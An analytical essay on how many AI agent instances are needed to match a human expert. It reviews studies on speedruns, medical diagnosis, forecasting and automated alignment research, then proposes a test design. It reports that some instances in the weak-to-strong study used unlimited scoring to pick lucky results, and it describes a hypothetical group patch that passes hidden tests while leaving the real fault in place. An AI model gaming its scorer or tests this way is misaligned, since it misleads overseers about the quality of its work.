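METR compared AI agents with human experts on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The starting point was a record of 85.56 seconds. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. METR then ran six agents at a total cost of more than $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement, so their horizon was zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found some, and the longest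 horizon was about $3,000. At METR's estimate of human costs, that amount buys a 1.2% improvement, or about one second.

If an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, two runs may not give twice the gain. METR explains why by comparing the work to picking apples. The agent picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones. A second run, or ten more instances working at the same time, will find most of the low apples already gone. A person is slower but can keep going after the agent has stopped. This limit is similar to the ceiling GPT-5 reached on FrontierMath after many attempts, but it applies to problems where the score can keep rising.

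The model also predicts that agents will gain less from code that other agents have already improved. METR's runs did not vary the number of agents, so they do not test how quickly the easy improvements run out. The human comparison is also weak, since nobody competed directly against the agents and the $2,500 figure rests largely on two interviews. METR thinks its agents also wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But it expects a more efficient set-up would mostly make the same improvements cheaper, not make the largest ones bigger.

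### Doctors and simulated panels

The best-known medical result for a group of AI instances comes from a study that did not test doctors. ScienceBlog's *Five AI Models Collaborate To Ace US Medical Licensing Exams* describes the study, published in *PLOS Digital Health* in October 2025, of a "council" of five GPT-4 instances. The instances discussed each question, and a facilitator program guided them towards a shared answer. On 325 questions, they scored 97%, 93% and 94% on the three parts of the exam.

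Those scores were higher than any single chatbot had achieved, but a discussion among five instances uses far more computation than a single quick answer. The exam is also for people seeking a medical licence, so a high score is evidence of the knowledge expected of a new doctor and only weak evidence of matching an experienced one. Each question gives the candidate the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, whereas Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, says in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) that no patient ever came to him with a nice summary.

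Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, starts with only a short description of the patient's complaint. It chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and revises its list of possible diagnoses as the answers come in. Microsoft published new results in *Science* in October 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the scores.

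| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients admitted to hospital | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The tests that the system ordered also cost only a third to a half as much as those the doctors ordered.

These large differences are probably not evidence about groups of instances. In Microsoft's first paper on the system, from 2025, a single language model played all five doctors on the panel, including one who proposed diagnoses and one who argued against the leading diagnosis. Kim and colleagues would count that as one agent. The model was also almost as accurate without the panel, which mainly made testing cheaper. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* describes the panel in the 2026 version as several virtual roles, which could mean one instance or several.

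In 2025 the doctors had to work without textbooks, search engines or AI, and they diagnosed about 20% of the cases correctly. In 2026 they could use textbooks and the internet, and they scored 36.1% on cases from the same journal. The doctors and some of the cases were different, but much of the increase probably came from being able to look things up. Accounts of the 2026 study don't mention the doctors having an AI assistant. A doctor using the same model as MAI-DxO would be much harder to beat, and so would a specialist, since generalists normally refer such unusual cases to someone else.

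The cases add some uncertainty. According to Libnanews, the emergency set leaves out patients who went straight to intensive care, and the simulation could make up an answer when a patient's record didn't contain one. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the official diagnosis in 13. If the remaining cases have a similar share of errors, both sides lost some marks for correct diagnoses. Microsoft plans to compare the system with independent doctors in a study of real patients at a Boston hospital.

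### Teams of forecasters

The forum post *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a rare contest between two groups, in which a team of the best forecasting programs and a team of professional forecasters answered the same questions. It reports scores of −11.3 and −8.9 for the last two quarters of 2024, then −17.7 and −20.0 for the first two of 2025, where a negative score means that the programs did worse. Only the −8.9 could plausibly be due to chance.

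A team of professionals is harder to beat than one professional, because combining several forecasts usually cancels some of their errors. The programs could therefore lose to the team and still beat its average member.

More recent systems seem to have caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top three entries on a preliminary ranking all come from the company Torchcast. Its system uses several agents to gather evidence and produce separate forecasts, then combines them. The institute expects many of the new entries to finish above its superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But Torchcast also trains some of its own models, and the ranking doesn't show how much of its success comes from better models and how much from using several agents.

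### Five instances and 28 researchers

Two studies from Anthropic come closest to comparing a small group of instances with experts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had five instances of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small language models out of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery. Each instance read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that the method closed. The instances posted their results and code on a shared forum and could build on each other's work.

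The human experts were 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each published on at least one of the problems. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven kinds of bad behaviour, and Chen and colleagues carried out each idea. On all seven, the best method from the instances beat the best human idea, and the instances took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

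The two sides worked under very different conditions.

| | Five instances | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours |
| Methods tried on each problem | About 150 | 1 to 7 |
| Feedback | A score after every attempt | None |
| Use of AI | Throughout | Only to find papers and write up the idea |
| Cost per hour | About $4 for each instance, plus chips | $150 |

The number of attempts alone gives the instances a big advantage. If the scores of 150 AI ideas and six human ideas came independently from the same bell curve, the best AI idea would on average score about 1.4 standard deviations higher than the best human one, even though neither side was better at generating ideas.

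Feedback may matter even more. A method scored zero if it damaged the model's general abilities, and on three of the seven problems no human idea scored above zero. An instance that failed this check could adjust its method and try again within the hour, but the researchers never learned that their ideas had failed, so they could not fix them.

Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they point out that taking the best of about 150 noisy scores exaggerates how good the winning method is. They see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, AI finds promising methods, and people refine them. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had stronger incentives and more time to develop better ideas.

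Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, makes the AI advantage look larger than the paper does. It says the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. In the paper, the best of the six human ideas on deception closed at least 51%, compared with 82% for the best AI method in the main run. The 20% is probably the average of the human ideas, which is not a fair comparison with the best of about 150 AI methods.

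Even so, the instances cost much less than a researcher. Running five of them for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each costs $128, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. The chips for the experiments cost extra, but Anthropic also had to pay for chips to test the human ideas. When a task has an automatic scorer and each attempt takes half an hour, a small group of instances can clearly search faster and more cheaply than a person.

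It is less clear that the instances needed to work as a group. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum, so that the five instances could not read one another's results, the best score on flattery fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, still above the best human idea's score of about 12%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the full system scored 29.4% in a different test in the same study, so the six-point drop could be due to chance.

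In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran a similar study with nine instances of the older Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to train a strong model using only the answers of a weaker one, some of which are wrong. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine instances reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

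The human researchers in this comparison also had less time and freedom. The instances worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have 112. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the instances could invent new ones. The instances could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, and some used this to select lucky results. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, it improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

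Wen and colleagues also found that the nine instances improved faster and finished higher when each was given a different research direction than when all nine chose their own. The instances that chose their own soon settled on the same few approaches. But Chen and colleagues later gave five instances of the newer model different human-written directions and found no benefit. The newer model may need less help to find a good approach, or the value of a starting direction may depend on the problem.

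### Three agent-workdays for every human one

Experiments like these are short and have automatic scorers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from everyday research, where tasks may be long and may lack an automatic scorer. By mid-August 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the people worked.

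This figure counts how long agents run, including subagents that other agents start, so it does not show that each researcher has the equivalent of three extra colleagues. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 workdays is 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human time. Three agents running through the working day, or one running day and night, would produce about that much.

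Running time is a poor measure of what agents achieve. Suppose the online shop charges customers twice because of a double retry, and sixteen instances spend an hour repairing its database, which works correctly. They have used two agent-workdays without stopping the double charges. A single instance that finds the double retry in 15 minutes solves the problem with about 3% of an agent-workday.

Spending has the same weakness. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of tokens a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its researchers, $7,000 would buy nearly six days of an expert's time. OpenAI pays less than the public price for its own models, but an outside company spending $7,000 a day would need its agents to do far more work than one expert to justify the expense.

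The number of experiments is a closer measure of research output than the number of tokens. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. In the OpenAI figures that Naam cites, the number of experiments grew far more slowly than the number of tokens. An experiment is only a step towards a result, and running twice as many tests of a bad idea does not teach a researcher twice as much.

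People also did part of the agents' work. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, which could be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. The 3.1 workdays are therefore part of what researchers and agents produced together, so they can't show how the agents would compare with a researcher if each worked alone.

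Agents at OpenAI seem to be doing work that experts used to do. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the company's main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding the sessions where it helped colleagues fix their experiments. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these activity figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time.

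### The missing comparison

None of these studies varied the number of instances while keeping the same expert for comparison. Chen and colleagues' five instances beat the human ideas on all seven problems, but one or two instances might also have done so, only later. No study both gave an expert the same model, scorer and deadline as the group and paid the expert well for a good result. In most of them, the people lacked the model, the scorer or both.

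METR expects a person who chooses well when to use an agent to do better than either the person or the agent alone, though it also cites a 2025 study in which people did worse with AI than without it. METR thinks an experiment comparing people with and without AI help would be hard to organise but very informative. To find a threshold number, the experiment would also have to include AI groups of several sizes.

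## What a threshold number of instances would mean

Before running that experiment, researchers would have to decide what "it takes n instances to match an expert" means. The number depends on the model, the expert, the tasks, the deadline, the budget and how often the group is allowed to fail.

### A definition

To define a threshold number, choose a set of tasks, a human baseline, a deadline T, a cost limit C and a reliability r. Let P(n) be the share of the tasks on which a group of n instances does work that meets the human baseline's standard, within the deadline and the cost limit. The threshold number is

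N = the smallest n for which P(n) ≥ r

When answers are either right or wrong, r can be the expert's success rate. The table applies this to the repeated-attempts example, in which one instance succeeds on an average of 20% of the tasks in every row.

| Conditions | Threshold number |
|---|---|
| The expert succeeds 80% of the time, and the group has a perfect checker | 8 |
| The expert succeeds 95% of the time | 14 |
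| The 80% expert gets two attempts as well | 15 |
| The group's checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | None |
| The model never solves 30% of the tasks | None |

The threshold is therefore a function of all these conditions, and nobody could print it on a model's specification sheet.

A tight deadline requires more instances, but the cost limit caps their number at C/(cT), where C is the cost limit, c is the price of running one instance for an hour, and T is the deadline in hours. Each instance in Anthropic's study of 28 researchers cost about $4 an hour. At that price, a limit of $400 and a deadline of eight hours allow twelve instances. If the job needs sixteen to finish on time, there is no threshold unless the limit is raised to at least $512.

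A group larger than the threshold may also fall short of the expert. In the earlier example, each instance spends 2% of its time reading messages from each teammate. If the expert does the work of ten instances working alone, thirteen instances fall just short and fourteen are enough, but 38 fall short again because they spend about three-quarters of their time reading. Only groups of 14 to 37 match this expert. An expert who does the work of fourteen instances working alone would beat every group, since no group does the work of more than thirteen.

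A curve of P(n) is more useful than the threshold alone because it would show how far a group of ten falls short and whether a group of fifty is safe or already too large.

### An expert worth four instances

The simplest case is a task that one instance can do, only more slowly than the expert. Suppose an expert gets through four times as much acceptable work per hour as one instance. If n instances do n^λ times the work of one, the group matches the expert when n^λ is at least 4, so

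N = 4^(1/λ)

Small differences in the parallelisation exponent, λ, change the threshold a great deal. Toby Ord's range for λ is 0.5 to 0.7. For an expert worth four instances, the threshold is 16 instances at 0.5 and eight at 0.7, where the formula gives 7.2. For an expert worth ten instances, it is 100 at 0.5 and 27 at 0.7. If λ were 0.2, matching even the expert worth four would take 1,024 instances.

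Sixteen is far below the roughly 310 instances an eight-chip server can hold, so memory isn't the obstacle. But the formula applies only if every instance runs at full speed, and instances on one machine slow each other down. If each runs at a fraction s of its solo speed, the threshold rises to (4/s)^(1/λ).

| Speed of each instance, compared with one alone | Threshold if λ is 0.5 | Threshold if λ is 0.7 |
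|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 8 |
| 50% | 64 | 20 |
| 25% | 256 | 53 |
| 12.5% | 1,024 | 142 |

The speed has to be the one the machine reaches with that many instances running, so the threshold is harder to reach than it appears from the table. An operator who needs 64 instances at half speed may find that the machine runs 64 at a quarter speed. The operator then needs 256, which run more slowly still.

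On the DGX Station, no group size with a published speed matches this expert on a shared job, because even sixteen instances do at most twice the work of one for any λ in Ord's range. On unrelated faults, where λ is 1, eight instances fall just short of the expert, while twelve are enough, doing 4.2 times the work of one. The threshold for unrelated faults is therefore between nine and twelve instances. It would be four if the instances didn't slow down.

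A full eight-chip server could do better. With an exponent of 0.5, 310 instances would match the expert if each kept at least 23% of its full speed. With an exponent of 0.7, each would need to keep only 7%. vLLM's guide doesn't give the speeds needed to check this.

These figures depend on one instance being able to finish the task eventually. If no instance would ever find the double retry in the online shop's program, the formula doesn't apply, because no number of instances could match the engineer who finds it.

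### Trading instances for thinking time

The amount of work one instance does can vary widely. A reasoning model can write a thousand tokens before it answers, or a million. Suppose a short attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and an attempt four times as long succeeds 50% of the time. With a perfect checker, the group needs eight short attempts or three long ones to match an expert who succeeds 80% of the time. The three long attempts use as much computation as twelve short ones, so a threshold number of instances means little without the computing budget of each instance.

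In *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research applies this reasoning to the largest estimates. Karnofsky, Finnveden and others had estimated that the computers used to train the first expert-level AI could also run tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents. Greenblatt points out that a model might first reach that level only by thinking for a very long time on each task, in which case the same computers could run far fewer human equivalents.

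His rough calculation assumes that, about three years after he wrote, a company has $15 million worth of computing power per hour. If an expert costs $300 an hour, that sum would pay for 50,000 experts. If AI costs ten times as much for the same work, the sum would pay for the work of only 5,000 experts. He multiplies this by four, because AI can work about four hours for every hour a person works, and gets 20,000 human equivalents.

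Greenblatt calls this a low-effort estimate and doesn't expect the shortage to last. GPT-4o mini came roughly a year and a half after GPT-4, was about 100 times cheaper, and was perhaps as capable overall, so the cost fell about twentyfold per year. He thinks the period with few expert-level AIs could last three months or less. He adds that a company might do better during this period to spend less on each task and complete more of them, even if the work falls below an expert's standard.

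Speed causes a similar problem with counting. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guesses that a company that has just automated all its AI research could run 20,000 instances, each about as good as the tenth-best human researcher and 50 times as fast. He gets 50 by multiplying four advantages and rounding down from 60: longer hours (3x), faster thinking (5x), better coordination (2x), and switching to a cheaper, faster model when it is good enough (2x).

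This workforce has 20,000 instances but does the work of a million researchers. Greenblatt describes it as a million people with the ability to combine fifty of themselves into one person who thinks fifty times as fast. When a fault has to be diagnosed one step at a time, that one fast thinker is much more useful than fifty people thinking at normal speed.

The phrase "human equivalents" also hides differences in skill. A reader replied to Greenblatt that AI systems will be much better than people at some things and much worse at others, so a single number could mislead. Greenblatt answered that the number still works as a lower bound if the AI is at least as good as a top expert at everything, because it could then replace the expert anywhere. The answer is sound, but it doesn't cover a group whose instances are excellent at writing code and poor at diagnosing faults, which might be worth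 twenty engineers for the first task and none for the second.

### Definitions that already contain a number

Several well-known definitions of advanced AI include a count, though usually not of AI instances. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo defines a "t-AGI" as an AI that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-hour AGI would beat them at exams and most office tasks, and a one-month AGI would beat them at writing large software applications. Ngo extends this to a "(t, n)-AGI", which beats any group of n people working together for time t. He usually thinks of superintelligence as an AI that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

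In Ngo's framework, n is the number of people the AI outperforms. He deliberately leaves out how many copies of the AI run and for how long. He expects that an AI able to do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. Even if he is right, that share could be a thousand servers, so his framework can't establish what one machine can do.

The threshold can also depend on how well the human expert already knows the material, so a human baseline should state this. One reader of Ngo's framework objected that the physicist Ed Witten could answer some questions about string theory in one second, but only because he has thought about the subject for decades. Ngo considers questions about one expert's own studies an unfair comparison. An engineer who has maintained the online shop's code for five years might find the double retry in an hour, while an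 equally skilled newcomer needs a day. The group's threshold could be much higher against the maintainer than against the newcomer.

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), one of the AI 2027 forecasts, defines a "superhuman coder" partly by how many AI agents a company can run. The company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power, so a company with 100 research engineers would need to be able to run 3,000 agents. On average, each agent must also finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

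This is close to a full specification, since it fixes the tasks, the people, the speed and the computing budget. One of the two forecasting methods also assumes 80% reliability, which the forecasters call highly uncertain. The threshold number is one, not 3,000, because a single agent already beats the best engineer. The other 2,999 agents show only how little computing power each agent needs. The threshold is also one in Anthropic's description of powerful AI, as quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. That description includes millions of instances, but each is more skilled than the most capable people.

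A later forecast from the same group, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), instead uses an "Automated Coder", which could replace a project's entire coding staff. This milestone doesn't specify a number of agents, so five or fifty thousand could meet it.

Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a much higher bar in *From AGI to ASI*. They reserve the word superintelligence for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. It should also finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time. One superintelligence may consist of millions of instances, so "tens of thousands" is also a number of people, not of instances.

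The experts in this definition have only the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues fix the date because people can do more as their tools improve. With no limit on tools, the experts could in theory build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. A threshold number also needs a fixed limit on the expert's tools, especially when the expert may use AI.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition under which a system is superintelligent if it does just as well alone as together with a large group of humans. A small group of instances could pass the ordinary threshold but fail this stricter test. If sixteen instances match the engineer, but the instances and the engineer together fix many more faults than either alone, the shop still has a good reason to employ the engineer.

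Company safety rules also have thresholds. OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability, a level the company could not rule out for its Astra model, is based on what a model can do and does not specify a number of instances. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

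This wording leaves open how many instances a tester should run. A tester who runs one instance for an hour could reach a different conclusion about the same model than one who runs a hundred for a week. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to revise its safety rules, so it could still specify the group size and computing budget for such tests. A fixed limit on the number of instances would be less useful, because fewer instances may do the same damage once the model improves.

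### A test that could find the threshold

A good test would use about 100 unpublished tasks from one field, such as faults in real programs that an expert can usually repair in a day. The researchers would publish the deadline, cost limit, required reliability and grading rules in advance. Otherwise they could look through the results for a deadline at which the group happened to win.

Experts would do the tasks under two conditions, without AI and with one instance of the same model. They would be limited to one because an expert who starts sixteen instances is supervising a group. Everyone would get the same files, tests and deadline, and the experts would earn more for better work. The researchers would also record how well each expert knew the program beforehand.

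The AI groups would have 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instances, all running on one specified machine so that any slowdown counts against the deadline. Each instance would have the same token allowance, so larger groups would have more tokens in total. The test would therefore need two controls to separate the effect of cooperation from the effect of extra tokens.

In one control, a single instance would work through the largest group's whole budget, continuing past the deadline and starting a new session whenever its context filled up. If the researchers saved its work along the way, this one run could serve as the comparison for every group size. In the other control, 32 instances would attempt each task separately, and the group's usual checker would choose among their results. Random selections of 2, 4, 8 or 16 of those attempts would give the scores for smaller groups. If the separate attempts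 scored as well as the groups that communicated, communication did not improve the results.

Graders shouldn't know whether a person or a group did the work. Hidden tests alone wouldn't be enough, since the group's patch for the online shop passed every test while leaving the double retry in place. A programmer who read the code would notice the retry, and could judge whether the repair was likely to cause trouble later. Hiding who did the work would be difficult, because AI-written code often has a recognisable style. The researchers could ask the graders to guess the source of each repair, and treat the grades with caution if the guesses were usually right.

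The report should include every failure, along with runs that crashed or went over budget, and should separate unfinished repairs from harmful ones. An expert and a group might both succeed on 80 tasks out of 100, but if the expert leaves the other 20 programs unchanged and the group breaks ten of them, few employers would consider their performance equal.

Even a test of this size would give only a range for the threshold. With 100 tasks and a success rate of 80%, chance leaves an uncertainty of about eight percentage points either way. In the repeated-attempts example, groups of 4, 8 and 16 instances would succeed 59%, 83% and 97% of the time. The test could show that 4 instances are too few and 16 are enough, which would put the threshold between 5 and 16. Distinguishing the success rate of 7 instances (79%) from that of 8 (83%) could take more than a thousand tasks.

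The cost would be moderate for a large AI company. At $4 per instance-hour and eight hours per task, the six groups would cost about $200,000, and the two controls would add about the same amount. With one person per task in each condition, the experts would cost $240,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its researchers. Writing the tasks, grading the work and repeating runs to see how much luck matters would cost extra.

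### After the next model release

The threshold reported in such a study would probably be out of date by the time the study appeared. If a new model works twice as fast, an expert who did four times as much work per hour as one instance now does only twice as much. The threshold then falls from 16 to 4 if λ is 0.5, and from 8 to 3 if λ is 0.7. Another doubling brings it down to one, because a single instance then matches the expert. The threshold falls faster than the model improves because the formula raises the expert's advantage to the power 1/λ.

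A new model can also create a threshold where none existed. In the earlier example, no group could match an expert who succeeded 80% of the time, because the model never solved 30% of the tasks. Even a careful study of that model would have found no threshold. If a new model cuts the unsolvable share to 15%, with no other improvement, nine instances are enough.

Cost can also change the answer. A group whose work matches the expert's but costs ten times as much fails any test that limits the group to the expert's pay. At Greenblatt's rate of a twentyfold fall per year, the group's cost would drop to the expert's pay in about nine months. *From AGI to ASI* gives a more conservative estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At exactly fourfold, the drop would take about 20 months.

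Newer models don't always lower the threshold on a given machine. A larger model leaves less memory for caches and may generate text more slowly, so a group of instances that meets the deadline in a data centre could miss it on one server. The software around the group may also need changes, as Cursor found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The expert with AI tools also gets the new model. If the model doubles both what one instance can do and what the expert can do with it, the expert is still worth four instances and the threshold stays at 16. Aided experts would therefore have to retake the test after each major release, on tasks they hadn't seen, while the results for unaided experts could remain in use for years if the tasks stayed secret.
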